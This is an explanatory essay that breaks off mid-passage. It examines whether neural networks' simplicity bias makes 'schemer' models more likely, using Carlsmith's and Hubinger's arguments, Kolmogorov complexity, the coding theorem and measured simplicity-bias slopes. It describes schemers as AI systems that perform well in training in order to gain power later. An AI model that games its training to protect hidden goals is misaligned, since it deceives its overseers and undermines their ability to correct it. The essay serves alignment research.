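# How strongly description-length differences translate into prior probability in neural networks

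## What does it mean for a schemer's goal to be simpler?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters. Training starts from random parameters and adjusts them in small steps, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), until the network scores well on the training task. Large networks have many more parameters than the task can determine, so many settings score equally well but can produce quite different behaviour in situations that training did not cover. Inductive bias is whatever makes training settle on some of these settings rather than others. One form is simplicity bias, a tendency towards functions with short descriptions.

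An advanced AI system might do well in training because it has the goal its developers intended. It might instead have a quite different goal, and do well because behaving well now could help it gain power later. One argument for expecting the hidden goal is that it can be simpler than the intended one. The strength of this argument depends on how many bits simpler the hidden goal is, and on how much the network's simplicity bias raises a goal's probability for each bit saved.

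### Schemers and their rivals

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses "schemer" to mean a model that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later, for itself or for other AIs. A schemer has to understand that it is in training and what training rewards. It also needs a goal that extends beyond the episode, which is the period over which training actively pushes the model to optimise, and it has to expect that scoring well now will serve that goal. The usual explanation is that training alters models that score badly, so a model that scores well keeps its goal intact until it can pursue it freely.

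Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode. Four kinds of model in Carlsmith's taxonomy would all collect the coins:

| Class | What the model ultimately pursues | Why it collects coins in training |
|---|---|---|
| Training saint | Gold coins on the episode (the "specified goal") | Coins are the goal |
| Misgeneralised non-training-gamer | Gold things in general on the episode | Coins are the only gold things in training |
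| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | High reward for the episode | Coins bring reward |
| Schemer | Some long-term goal, such as gold over all time | Reward now improves its chances of power later |

Reward in training cannot distinguish the four models, but their behaviour in other situations can. For example, when gold cupcakes are easier to reach than gold coins, the misgeneralised model goes for the cupcakes, while the saint still goes for the coins. The reward seeker and the schemer both aim at the reward process itself, which Carlsmith calls "training-gaming", a term he borrows. The reward seeker is like an engineer who values good performance reviews for their own sake, while the schemer is like an engineer who wants them for what they bring later. Real systems may well mix these motives.

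In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) make almost the same distinction in terms of cause and effect. They define a schemer as an AI that pursues something that results from its gaining influence through training. A "fitness-seeker", a broader class that includes reward seekers, pursues that influence itself or a close cause of it.

### The simplicity argument

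The version of the argument that Carlsmith examines comes from a talk by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger (2022), *How likely is deceptive alignment?* Hubinger pictures a model as three parts: a world model, which holds its knowledge of how things work; an optimisation procedure, which finds ways of reaching a goal in that world; and the goal. Write K for description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object on a fixed universal machine. The picture then amounts to

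K(model) ≈ K(world model) + K(optimisation procedure) + K(goal)

Any model that does well at demanding tasks has to understand the world and plan, so Hubinger treats the first two terms as essentially the same in every class and compares only the goals.

Hubinger's classes differ a little from Carlsmith's. An "internally aligned" model encodes the training objective in full, so its description must include all of the objective's complexity. A "corrigibly aligned" model encodes a pointer to something in its world model that determines the objective, so its description must include the simplest pointer that picks out the right thing in every case. A "deceptively aligned" model, roughly Carlsmith's schemer, needs only the simplest long-term goal available, which could be about paperclips, stamps or gold coins. As developers train for more complicated objectives, the aligned models need longer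 descriptions while the schemer's stays the same length, so past some point the schemer's is the shortest.

Hubinger argues that a schemer does not have to store more than other models, even though it needs both a goal of its own and an understanding of what training rewards. A network stores its weights but computes its activations afresh each time it runs. Every class of model already stores the relevant knowledge in the shared world model, and the schemer works out how to act on it during each run. This requires extra computation, and Hubinger concedes that schemers are at a disadvantage on speed, but it adds nothing to the stored description.

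Carlsmith is less sure that the goal is the only term that differs, because reasoning about the value of reward, or about when to defect, may need machinery with its own parameters. The doubt seems fair, since Hubinger offers the three-part picture as something concrete to analyse and doesn't expect real models to divide so neatly.

Step by step, the argument runs:

1. Schemers and several kinds of non-schemer can all score about equally well in training.
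2. A very wide range of long-term goals can motivate scheming, whereas a non-schemer's goal has to stay close to what training rewards.
3. With so many goals to choose from, the simplest goal that motivates scheming is simpler than the simplest goal in any rival class.
4. The models are equally complex in all other respects.
5. Among models that score equally well, training is more likely to produce a simpler one.
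6. So training is more likely to produce a schemer than a rival.

How much simpler a schemer's goal can be depends heavily on what the developers are training for. It might be much simpler than a specified goal like "follow instructions helpfully, harmlessly and honestly", but there is much less room to simplify "get gold coins on the episode". Carlsmith accepts that schemers can probably have simpler goals, other things equal, but suspects that the difference is small.

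In its most extreme form, the claim about training is that SGD always finds the simplest goal. A model trained entirely on gold coins might then end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, if that were the simplest long-term goal available. Carlsmith doubts predictions of this sort. Proponents can instead claim a milder bias, which makes simpler models more likely without making the simplest one certain. But they then need to say how strong the bias is, because "more likely" could mean a thousand times more likely or barely more likely.

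### Bits, odds and the slope

Odds compare two probabilities by dividing one by the other. Odds of 4 to 1 in favour of something correspond to a probability of 4/5, or 80%. The base-2 logarithm of the odds expresses them in bits. Even odds are 0 bits and each doubling adds one bit, so 2 to 1 is 1 bit and 4 to 1 is 2 bits.

In an example from Arbital's online tutorial *Bayes' rule*, either Andrew or Betty will collect a visitor from the airport, and the odds start at even, or 0 bits. The visitor sees a blue car, which Andrew is twice as likely to drive, so this clue counts one bit against Betty. The driver honks, which Betty is four times as likely to do, so this counts two bits for her. The car was already waiting, which is twice as likely with Betty, so this adds one more bit. If the three clues are independent, the bits add up to 0 − 1 + 2 + 1 = 2, and the odds are 4 to 1 that Betty is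 driving.

Description lengths also come in bits. Converting a difference in length into odds requires knowing how probability depends on length, and for neural networks the relevant probability is the prior over functions. A function here is the complete table of a network's outputs, one for each possible input. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) defines the parameter-function map as the rule that takes a network's parameters to the function it computes. The prior P(f) is the probability that parameters drawn at random produce the function f.

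One of their networks takes seven yes-or-no inputs and gives one yes-or-no output. Seven such inputs allow 2⁷ = 128 different combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. A map without any bias would give each of them the same minute probability. Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled parameters many millions of times and counted how often each function appeared. The frequencies differed by many orders of magnitude, and the functions that came up most often were all simple ones. They compared the results with a bound that earlier work had derived for input-output maps in general:

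P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

K̃ is estimated complexity, a computable stand-in for K, which no algorithm can compute in general. The slope a and the offset b depend on the map but not on the function. Suppose that two functions both lie close to the bound, and that the first has a description ΔK bits shorter than the second. Dividing one probability by the other cancels b and leaves 2^(a × ΔK). Hence

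log₂(odds) = a × ΔK

The formula needs that supposition, because a bound only caps a probability and a function can fall well below the cap.

A prior describes a network before training, and the argument about schemers concerns what comes out afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, write the probability of a function f after training on data S as

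P(f|S) = P(S|f) × P(f) / P(S)

If a function f fits all the training data S, then P(S|f) equals 1, and P(S) is the same for every function. Training therefore leaves the odds between two such functions unchanged. So if a schemer and a saint both fit the training data perfectly, their relative probability depends only on the prior. This assumes that SGD selects among well-fitting functions roughly as a random draw of parameters would, which Valle Pérez and colleagues explicitly describe as an informal assumption.

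Applying the formula to goals also requires treating ΔK as the difference in description length between two goals. This works under Hubinger's decomposition because the world model and the optimisation procedure cancel when we subtract one total description length from the other.

The slope matters a lot. Suppose a schemer's goal is 10 bits simpler than a saint's. At a = 1, the odds in the schemer's favour are 2¹⁰ to 1, or about 1,000 to 1. If these are the only two possible models, that is a probability of 99.9%. At a = 0.1, the same 10 bits give odds of 2¹ to 1, or 67%, and the schemer's goal would have to be 100 bits simpler to bring the odds back to about 1,000 to 1. Much of the intuition about simplicity comes from Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which corresponds to a slope of 1, but the slope for neural networks has to be found by experiment.

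These odds compare one particular goal with one other. Hubinger extends the comparison to whole classes of goals by using the simplest goal in each class to represent the rest.

### Three senses of "simple"

All of this presupposes a way of measuring simplicity, and Carlsmith finds at least three in circulation.

Hubinger mostly uses "simple" to mean that the algorithm a model's weights implement would be short if rewritten as code, say in Python. Carlsmith calls this re-writing simplicity, and it is closely related to K. Its weakness is that it depends on the choice of language. Any universal language can imitate any other using a translating program, so lengths in two languages differ by at most a constant. Theorists often ignore this constant, but Carlsmith is not convinced that it is harmless here. If two goals differ by 10 bits, a constant of 100 bits could reverse their order.

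Parameter simplicity is measured by the number of parameters a network uses to encode the algorithm. This is vaguer, since nobody has settled how to count them, but it doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of language, and parameters are a limited resource in SGD training. Carlsmith thinks the most compelling reason to expect a preference for simplicity is that parameters not needed for one job can be used for others, which should raise the model's reward. Mallen and Shlegeris also speak of a motivation that takes fewer parameters to represent. However, a saving in parameters has to be converted into bits before it can enter the formula.

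Carlsmith calls the remaining sense trivial, because in it "simpler" just means "more probable to begin with". If a thousand people in a town are equally likely to be the murderer, then "the murderer is a man" is simpler than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", since it covers more of the suspects and takes fewer bits of evidence to establish. Hubinger's talk mentions code length, but it comes close to this trivial sense when it also describes simplicity as the number of bits needed to hit a target in the space of possible models, and infers that schemers need fewer bits because there are more of them. The larger number of schemers does not show that any single schemer has a shorter description than any single saint, which the simplicity argument requires.

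The trivial sense defines a function's complexity by how often random parameters produce it, so each bit saved doubles the probability and the slope is exactly 1. The slope can be measured only when the complexity score is computed independently of that frequency, using a programming language or a compression algorithm.

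## Why would one extra bit halve a program's probability?

The slope of 1 goes back to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 proposal for assigning every hypothesis a probability before seeing any data. He treated hypotheses as computer programs and asked how often a computer would run each one if its input were random.

### Programs from coin flips

*Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) describes the standard set-up, a universal prefix machine that reads its program from a tape of 0s and 1s, with each bit decided by a fair coin flip. "Universal" means that the machine can run any program that any other computer can run. "Prefix" means that no program may be the beginning of another. The set 0, 10, 110, 111 satisfies this rule, but 0, 01, 10 does not, because 0 is the beginning of 01. Under this rule, the machine can detect where a program ends without an end marker.

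When fair coin flips fill a machine's program tape, an extra bit halves a program's probability because one more flip has to match the program. Each flip matches with probability 1/2, so the first l flips spell out a particular program of length l with probability 2^(−l). Suppose that on some machine the program 10 prints "A" and the program 01101 prints "B". The tape begins with 10 one time in 4 and with 01101 one time in 32, so the first program, which is 3 bits shorter, is 2³ = 8 times as likely.

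The prefix rule also keeps the probabilities of all programs from adding up to more than 1, a limit called Kraft's inequality. Because no program is the beginning of another, a tape can begin with at most one program. If every string counted as a program, the two 1-bit programs would have a total probability of 1, the four 2-bit programs would add another 1, and so on for each length.

Several programs may print the same output. Solomonoff's prior for an output x adds up their probabilities:

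P(x) = sum of 2^(−l(p)) over all programs p that print x

If a second program of 7 bits also printed "B", the probability of "B" would rise from 4/128 to 5/128.

Hutter and colleagues illustrate the effect with a string of a hundred 1s. If coin flips choose the bits of the string directly, its probability is 2^(−100), or about 10^(−30), the same as for any other string of that length. When coin flips choose the bits of a program instead, the output is far more likely to be a hundred 1s than a particular typical string of that length, because a short loop prints the 1s and a typical string has no program much shorter than itself.

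### The padding argument

A neural network has a fixed number of parameters, so a closer comparison is a uniform prior over programs of a fixed length. This prior has no explicit length penalty, but it produces the same halving per extra bit.

There are 256 strings of 8 bits. If the machine ignores whatever follows the end of a program, the program 10 leaves six bits free, so the machine runs it on 2⁶ = 64 of the strings. The program 01101 leaves three bits free, so the machine runs it on only 2³ = 8. The odds are 8 to 1 in favor of the shorter program. In general, a program of length l runs on 2^(n−l) of the 2ⁿ strings of length n, a share of 2^(−l), as Müller shows in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. This share doesn't depend on n, as long as the strings are long enough to hold both programs.

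*The Coding Theorem*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, credits the name "padding argument" to Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who used it after Matthias Dellago and Lucius Bushnaq had rediscovered the idea. Another post, *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?*, gives the example of a 1,000-bit program, which has nearly 2^1000 versions of 2,000 bits, each with a different stretch of code that never runs. It asks whether Solomonoff's prior therefore rewards simplicity twice, once through the number of copies and again through the weight 2^(−l).

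Solomonoff's prior halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Counting longer copies of the program, padded with unused code, adds little to that weight. If marking off the unused code takes 10 bits, a 1,000-bit program has about 2^990 copies that are 2,000 bits long. Each has a weight of 2^(−2000), so together they add about 0.1% to the weight of the original program. If every program up to some enormous length is equally likely instead, counting copies gives almost the same odds as Solomonoff's prior, because each extra bit in the original program halves the number of copies.

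This makes the argument attractive to people who study neural networks. A prior over parameters usually contains no penalty for complicated functions, but a simple function might still be common because it leaves more parameters free to vary. Establishing whether networks work this way requires separate evidence.

The halving also depends on the machine ignoring padding, whatever bits it contains. *Algorithmic Temperature Induced by Adopted Regular Universal Turing Machine* (Imafuku, 2025) drops this assumption and splits each program into a core, which determines the output, and a wrapper, which doesn't affect it. If the number of permitted wrappers grows by a factor μ with each extra symbol, a core of length L gets a weight proportional to μ^(−L). When every binary string is a permitted wrapper, μ equals 2.

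If a wrapper may not contain two 1s in a row, the number of wrappers grows by a factor μ of about 1.62 per bit. A core that is 10 bits shorter is then about 123 times as likely, compared with 1,024 times under free padding. The slope a equals log₂ μ, which here is about 0.69. If μ were 1, length would make no difference. So even for idealised computers, a slope of 1 requires the spare bits to be completely free.

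### Does length have to count at all?

A more general reason for favouring short programs doesn't depend on coins or padding. There are infinitely many programs, and their probabilities can add up to no more than 1. At most 100 programs can therefore have a probability of 1% or more, and any program longer than all of those must have a probability below 1%. The same reasoning applies to any smaller threshold above zero, so probabilities must approach zero as programs get longer. Every program can still have a nonzero probability, because an infinite series such as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … can have a finite sum.

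However, the requirement doesn't determine whether a program's prior probability should halve with each extra bit, fall to a quarter, or shrink at some other rate. One reply to the post about double-counting argues that exponential decay is the mildest penalty possible, since the number of programs grows exponentially with length. This is true of the average probability, which cannot exceed 2^(−l) if there are 2^l programs of length l.

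Individual programs can still depart from the average by any amount. A prior could assign probability 1/2 to a single 1,000-bit program and divide the rest among all the others. It could also rank any finite set of programs in any order, because the requirement applies only as lengths go to infinity. Comparing a schemer's goal with a saint's goal involves only two descriptions, so normalisation alone gives no reason to think the shorter one is more probable, let alone 2^ΔK times as probable.

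### From programs to outputs

The halving so far applies to single programs, but a goal or a function is something that many different programs could compute. In 1974 Leonid Levin proved the coding theorem, which connects an output's total probability with the length of its shortest program:

2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + O(1))

The term O(1) stands for a constant that depends on the machine but not on x.

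The left-hand side is easy to prove. The shortest program for x has K(x) bits, so coin flips produce it with probability 2^(−K(x)), and any other programs for x can only add to this. Every simple output is therefore likely. The right-hand side means that longer programs, however many there are, never raise the total by more than a constant factor, so an output that comes up often must have a short program. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) remark in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* that this side is neither obvious nor straightforward.

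The proof in *The Coding Theorem* constructs the short program:

1. Run all possible programs in parallel, one step at a time, and keep a running total of the probability found so far for each output.
2. Whenever the total for x first passes a threshold 2^(−k), reserve a new codeword for x that is about k bits long. Kraft's inequality guarantees that there are enough codewords to go round.
3. To decode a codeword, repeat the whole procedure until it assigns that codeword, and then print the corresponding output.

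The decoder is one fixed program. Adding the codeword for x to it gives a program that outputs x and has a length of about −log₂ P(x) bits plus a constant, which is mostly the length of the decoder.

The constant loosens the link between length and odds. Write P(x) = 2^(−K(x) + c(x)), where c(x) lies between 0 and some maximum c. If x has a description ΔK bits shorter than y, then

log₂(P(x)/P(y)) = ΔK + c(x) − c(y)

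which can lie anywhere from ΔK − c to ΔK + c. If c were 20, an advantage of 10 bits would be compatible with anything from odds of about 1,000 to 1 against x to odds of about a billion to 1 in its favour. For differences of thousands of bits the constant hardly matters, and the slope is close to 1. Dingle and colleagues stress that such constants are unknown and provably negligible only in the limit of large complexity. For maps that a computer can always evaluate, which include neural networks, they derive a weaker result that keeps only the upper bound.

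### A change of machine

The complexity K itself depends on the choice of machine. The invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant M such that, for every x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ M

M is the length of the longer of two translating programs, one that lets U run V's programs and one that lets V run U's.

Suppose that M = 100 and that a schemer's goal is 20 bits shorter than a saint's on machine U. The invariance theorem allows the following lengths on machine V:

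| Machine | Schemer's goal | Saint's goal | Schemer's advantage | Odds at a slope of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 500 bits | 520 bits | 20 bits | About a million to 1 for the schemer |
| V | 560 bits | 450 bits | −110 bits | About 10³³ to 1 for the saint |

Since each length can change by up to 100 bits, the difference between them can change by up to 200. The goal with the shorter description is certain to keep its advantage only if that advantage is more than 200 bits. This is a worst case, and switching between two ordinary programming languages might change the difference for a particular pair of goals by much less, but the invariance theorem doesn't guarantee it.

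Müller shows how strongly a string's probability can depend on the choice of universal machine. Let s be the result of a million coin tosses. On a natural machine, U_nice, s almost certainly has no short program, so its probability is about 2^(−1,000,000). Now define a machine U_bad that prints s if the first bit of its input is 0. If the first bit is 1, U_bad runs the rest of the input exactly as U_nice would. U_bad is still universal, and every program for U_nice works on it with one extra bit at the front, but the probability of s on U_bad is more than 1/2.

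Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, reply that dependence on the machine is a problem mainly for outputs of low complexity, because the constant is small compared with the length of a long description. This helps when comparing a very complex output with a simple one, but not when comparing two complex goals of almost the same length, because the constant need not be small compared with the difference between their lengths.

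Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that how much the invariance theorem guarantees depends on whether one fixes the machines or the sequence first. For any two fixed machines, the complexities per symbol converge as the sequence gets longer. But for a fixed sequence, the two complexities can differ by any amount, depending on which machines one then chooses. The case of goals seems closer to the second, since the two goals are given and nobody knows which machine is right.

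### Is the choice of language arbitrary?

Critics of Solomonoff's prior conclude that it only moves the arbitrariness from the prior to the language. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) state this objection very generally in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. For any prior ν, one can give each x a codeword of about log₂(1/ν(x)) bits. The most probable things then have the shortest descriptions, so any preference counts as a preference for simplicity. Carlsmith's trivial sense of "simple" has the same defect.

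Arithmetic modulo 19, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 18, illustrates the problem. Suppose an unknown function sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The obvious guess, f(x) = x, and the function g(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fit these observations equally well, but f sends 0 to 0 and g sends 0 to 9. f belongs to the family of 361 functions of the form a₁x + a₀, and g belongs to an equally large family of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. In a language that had x³ − 4x² built in, g would be as short as f is in ours.

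One reply is to use a language that nobody designed for the purpose. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, suggest the assembly language of a computer's processor. Someone could invent a language in which the command "print j" produces a long random string, but the same program compiled into assembly language would have to contain the whole string. Using assembly language therefore rules out blatant tricks such as U_bad. Small differences in program length remain because processors have different instruction sets, and there is no obvious reason why a neural network's biases should match any of them.

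Müller looked for a mathematical way to pick out the natural machines. U_bad needs one bit to imitate U_nice, whereas U_nice needs about a million bits to imitate U_bad, so perhaps a machine is unnatural if other machines need many bits to imitate it. He defined a random walk in which the current machine reads a random bit and the walk moves to the machine that the current one imitates from then on. The share of time the walk spent at each machine would measure how natural that machine was.

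Müller proved that no such long-run shares exist for the set of all universal machines. The walk can escape along an endless series of machines, each imitating the next with a probability close to 1. Smaller sets of machines can have well-defined shares, but no set is uniquely natural, because relabelling the machines' outputs turns any set into another that is just as good. He argues that any other attempt to remove the dependence on the machine would face the same ambiguity.

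Defenders can also say that the prior stops mattering once enough data arrive, but this doesn't apply to a schemer and a saint that both fit all the training data, because those data leave their relative probability unchanged. Rathmanner and Hutter show that a Bayesian predictor's forecasts converge on the truth from any prior that gives the true hypothesis some probability, though they accept that the choice of prior can matter a lot in the short term.

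Ebtekar and colleagues propose favouring programs that are short given the information already available, which they call the information vantage point, instead of searching for absolute simplicity. A description can be shorter when its reader already has more information. The full text of *Hamlet* is a long string, and a compressed file is shorter. A computer with internet access needs only a one-line download command, and someone who has memorised the play needs only the words "Text of Hamlet".

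Formally, they give a universal machine a second input tape, q, which holds all the background information and could be a snapshot of the World Wide Web. A program of length l still has weight 2^(−l), but it can now consult q. The relevant measure is therefore a form of conditional complexity, K(x|q), the length of the shortest program for x when q is available. If q contains interpreters for other languages, a program can call one by its address instead of including a whole translator. This makes the choice of the original machine much less important.

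A theorem about prediction supports the proposal. A predictor's loss on some data is the logarithm of 1 over the probability it gave those data. Up to a constant, the universal predictor's loss exceeds any rival's by at most the amount of information about the data that the rival's code contains and q does not. A further proof shows that no short program can be relied on to create such information. A rival can therefore do much better only if someone has built information about the data into it.

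The proposal replaces an arbitrary choice of language with one that depends on what the learner already has. For an untrained network, Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that q might consist of common computing primitives, while for a pretrained one it might include the training data or the learned weights. Two goals could easily rank differently in these cases, because a goal that takes thousands of bits to describe from scratch may need only a short pointer once q contains the relevant concept.

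But the theorem is less informative about goals than about prediction, because it limits the total loss on a body of data, and two goals that predict the training data equally well have the same loss. Its constant also depends on the machine. Ebtekar and colleagues note that one can choose a machine that keeps such constants small, but a comparison decided by 20 bits would still depend on the details of the machine and of q.

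Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains why Solomonoff's predictor is reliable. The predictor is reliable because it gives some fixed share of its weight to every rival in a very wide class, and many other weightings do the same. He thinks an argument that one machine is the natural choice would amount to an argument for a particular inductive bias.

Sterkenburg applies the point to the experiments of Mingard and colleagues, who found that a network's prior follows a complexity score based on Lempel–Ziv (LZ) compression. The score counts how many new words a string adds to a compressor's dictionary. Sterkenburg accepts the result as an interesting finding about the bias of those networks, but he sees little use in treating the LZ score as a stand-in for a universal measure of simplicity. If he is right, a slope measured with LZ complexity describes how a network's prior varies with LZ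 complexity, and applying it to other kinds of bits needs a separate argument.

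## What does the slope in the simplicity-bias bound measure?

The proof behind the simplicity-bias bound gives a slope of exactly 1. Other slopes appear only when a computable score, such as LZ complexity, replaces Kolmogorov complexity. A slope of 0.3 may therefore reflect the scale of the score, a weak bias in the map, or both. Seeing where the slope enters the derivation helps to tell these apart.

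### From a list of outputs to a bound

Dingle and colleagues start from a map f that a computer can always evaluate and that has finitely many inputs. The number n gives the size of the input, so a map with binary inputs has 2ⁿ of them. P(x) is the share of inputs that produce the output x. The derivation runs:

1. Run f on every input and list the outputs with their probabilities. A short program can do this if it already has f and n.
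2. Divide the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each output, and make each segment as long as the output's probability.
3. Write the midpoint of each segment in binary and keep only the first 1 − log₂ P(x) digits or so, which are enough to identify the segment. These digits are the output's Shannon–Fano–Elias codeword.
4. To recover x from its codeword, rebuild the list and find the segment that the codeword points to.

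For example, a map with three-bit inputs has eight of them, which might produce four outputs as follows:

| Output | Inputs that produce it | P(x) | Segment | Midpoint in binary | Codeword |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1/2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.01 | 01 |
| B | 2 | 1/4 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.101 | 101 |
| C | 1 | 1/8 | 0.75 to 0.875 | 0.1101 | 1101 |
| D | 1 | 1/8 | 0.875 to 1 | 0.1111 | 1111 |

Each halving of the probability adds one bit to the codeword. As in the proof of the coding theorem, the codeword and a fixed decoder together make a program for x, so K(x|f,n) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + O(1). This rearranges to

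P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x|f,n) + O(1))

If f and n take few bits to describe compared with x, knowing them shortens the description of x only slightly, so the conditional complexity K(x|f,n) is close to K(x).

The proof requires a finite set of inputs, which here are the settings of a network's parameters. This set is finite in practice because a computer stores each parameter with limited precision, although theorists usually treat parameters as real numbers. The settings need not be equally likely, as long as a short program can compute their probabilities.

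The last step is an assumption. Dingle and colleagues replace K with the computable estimate K̃ and let the slope and offset absorb the discrepancy:

P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b)

They call this an ansatz, meaning an assumed form that has to prove itself against data. (The offset b has the opposite sign in the version that Valle Pérez and colleagues use for neural networks.)

### Which maps the bound covers

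Dingle and colleagues place five conditions on the map:

- It is simple, in that f and n together take far fewer bits to describe than a typical output.
- It has many more inputs than outputs, which leaves room for probabilities to differ.
- It has a large number of outputs.
- It is nonlinear, because a linear map cannot favour any output.
- Few of its outputs are pseudorandom. The digits of π have a short program, but a compression algorithm finds no pattern in them and scores them as complex.

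A neural network's parameter-function map seems to meet the conditions for the simplicity-bias bound, because a short program can describe how the layers work and a great many parameter settings compute the same function.

The conditions do not guarantee a bias. In *Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems*, Dingle, Alaskandarani and colleagues (2024) tested five simple systems from chaos theory and found simplicity bias in three. They add that nobody fully understands which systems will show it.

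A map can also be strongly biased without favouring simplicity. In 2018, Dingle and colleagues multiplied 32-bit inputs by a 32 × 32 matrix of random 1s and −1s, then turned each number in the result into a 0 or a 1 according to its sign. Over half of the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but an output's probability did not correlate with its complexity. This map violates the condition that the map be simple, since the matrix takes 1,024 bits to describe and an output has only 32. They then built matrices in which each row repeats the row above, shifted by one place, so that the first row determines the whole matrix. Simplicity bias appeared only when the first row was very simple.

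The matrix map looks like a layer of a neural network, but its matrix is fixed and is part of the map. A network's weights are the random input to the parameter-function map, so they add nothing to the map's description. Data can add a lot to that description. If the output lists the labels a network gives to a fixed set of photographs, the photographs are part of the map, and the bound applies only to the output's complexity given the photographs.

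### Is the bound vacuous?

Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments*, worries that this theorem shows very little. The summary he had read, much like the steps above, assigned short codewords to probable outputs and concluded that probable outputs have short descriptions. This works for any distribution, so "simple" would have only its trivial sense. In the table, A has a shorter codeword than D only because more inputs produce it. If four inputs had produced D instead, D would have had the two-bit codeword.

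The objection succeeds if f can be anything, because a sufficiently complicated map can give high probability to an arbitrary list of functions. Requiring the map to be simple prevents this. Suppose a network's architecture takes 1,000 bits to describe, and random parameters produce some function one time in a thousand. That function then has a program of about 1,010 bits plus a constant, in a language chosen without reference to the network. The theorem therefore rules out a probability of one in a thousand for a function whose shortest program has a million bits.

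Experiments add content to the claim when they measure complexity with an independent score, such as LZ complexity. Carlsmith finds such results more substantive and interesting than the theorem.

The random matrix shows that such experiments could have turned out differently. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, 2024) studied untrained networks with random weights and found that simplicity bias is not inherent in neural networks. It depends on components such as ReLUs (units that keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with 0), residual connections and layer normalisation. Other architectures can favour any level of complexity.

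Teney's finding is compatible with the bound because the bound applies to each output individually. Roughly 2^K strings have a complexity of K bits, so complex functions can be common as a group even if each one is extremely rare.

Which complexity score to use remains an open question. In a comment on the post *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, the writer whose blog article the post discusses agrees that Kolmogorov complexity is not the best measure here and says it comes in only because of the theorem. The exponential form, at least, does not seem to depend on LZ complexity. *How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly* (2026) studies shapes that build themselves from small blocks according to random rules, and compares their probabilities with three complexity scores. Under each score, the highest probability at a given complexity fell roughly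 exponentially as complexity rose. But the slope will generally differ between scores that have different scales.

### Predicting the slope without measuring any bias

Dingle and colleagues give a formula for the slope that needs no probabilities at all. By default they take b to be about 0, so that the bound starts at a probability of 1 for an output with K̃ = 0. They expect it to fall to about 1/N_O for the most complex outputs, where N_O is the number of possible outputs. Setting 2^(−a × max K̃) equal to 1/N_O gives

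a ≈ log₂(N_O) / max K̃

They describe the result as typically within an order of magnitude of 1. For four of their maps it gave the following slopes:

| Map | What an output is | Slope a |
|---|---|---|
| RNA folding | Bonding pattern of a 55-letter sequence | 0.32 |
| Circadian rhythm model | Rises and falls of a chemical concentration | 0.31 |
| Financial trading model | Whether a price is above or below a threshold at 40 times | 0.60 |
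| Plant growth model | Branching shape | 0.13 |

The slopes in this table are scale factors that Dingle and colleagues calculated from the number of outputs and the highest score, so they don't show that RNA folding has about half the bias of the trading model. The evidence of bias is that the observed probabilities then stayed close to the predicted line, and remarkably close for RNA.

The trading model shows how the scale factor arises. Its outputs are all the 2⁴⁰ strings of 40 bits, so a slope of 0.60 implies a highest score of 40/0.60, or about 67. Any 40-bit string can be written out in 40 bits, so each unit of the score is worth about 0.6 of a true bit.

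LZ scores tend to be too high for short strings because of how they are computed. Dingle and colleagues count the words in the compressor's dictionary for the string read forwards and for the string read backwards, average the two counts, and multiply by log₂ of the string's length. The result approaches the right value for very long strings but can exceed the length of a short one.

### A change of units or a weaker bias?

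A network with seven yes-or-no inputs computes functions that can be written as 128-bit strings. Suppose an estimator gives a typical random string of this length a score of 160. LZ complexity would give about this score if the string splits into about 23 words, since log₂ 128 is 7 and 23 × 7 = 161. The formula then gives a = 128/160 = 0.8. Two functions that differ by 10 units on this scale differ by 8 true bits, and if both lie on the line, the odds between them are 2⁸, or 256 to 1. Solomonoff's prior gives the same odds for a difference of 8 bits, so the bias is at full strength.

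Suppose instead that the estimator is accurate and the slope is still 0.8. Two functions that differ by 10 units then differ by 10 true bits. The odds are again 256 to 1, so the bias per true bit is weaker than under Solomonoff's prior, which would give 1,024 to 1.

The difference matters when somebody estimates the length of a goal in true bits and then borrows a slope from an experiment. For a schemer's goal that is 10 true bits shorter than a saint's, the odds at various measured slopes would be:

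| Measured slope | If it reflects only units | If it reflects only a weaker bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1,024 to 1 | 256 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1,024 to 1 | 32 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 1,024 to 1 | 8 to 1 |

The way to separate the two is to put the score on the right scale before fitting a slope. Dingle, Alaskandarani and colleagues do this with

K̃(x) = log₂(N_O) × (C(x) − min C) / (max C − min C)

where C is the raw LZ score. The simplest output now scores 0 and the most complex scores log₂(N_O), which is 25 for strings of 25 bits. A full-strength bias then has a slope of 1, and a lower slope points to something other than units.

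They applied this to the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with μx(1 − x). Recording whether each of 25 successive values is at least 0.5 gives a 25-bit string. When μ is small the values settle down and the string is simple, and when μ is close to 4 they are often chaotic. Dingle and colleagues drew a million random starting points for each of several ranges of μ and fitted a line to the upper edge of the data. They report slopes in powers of 10, which convert to halvings per bit as follows:

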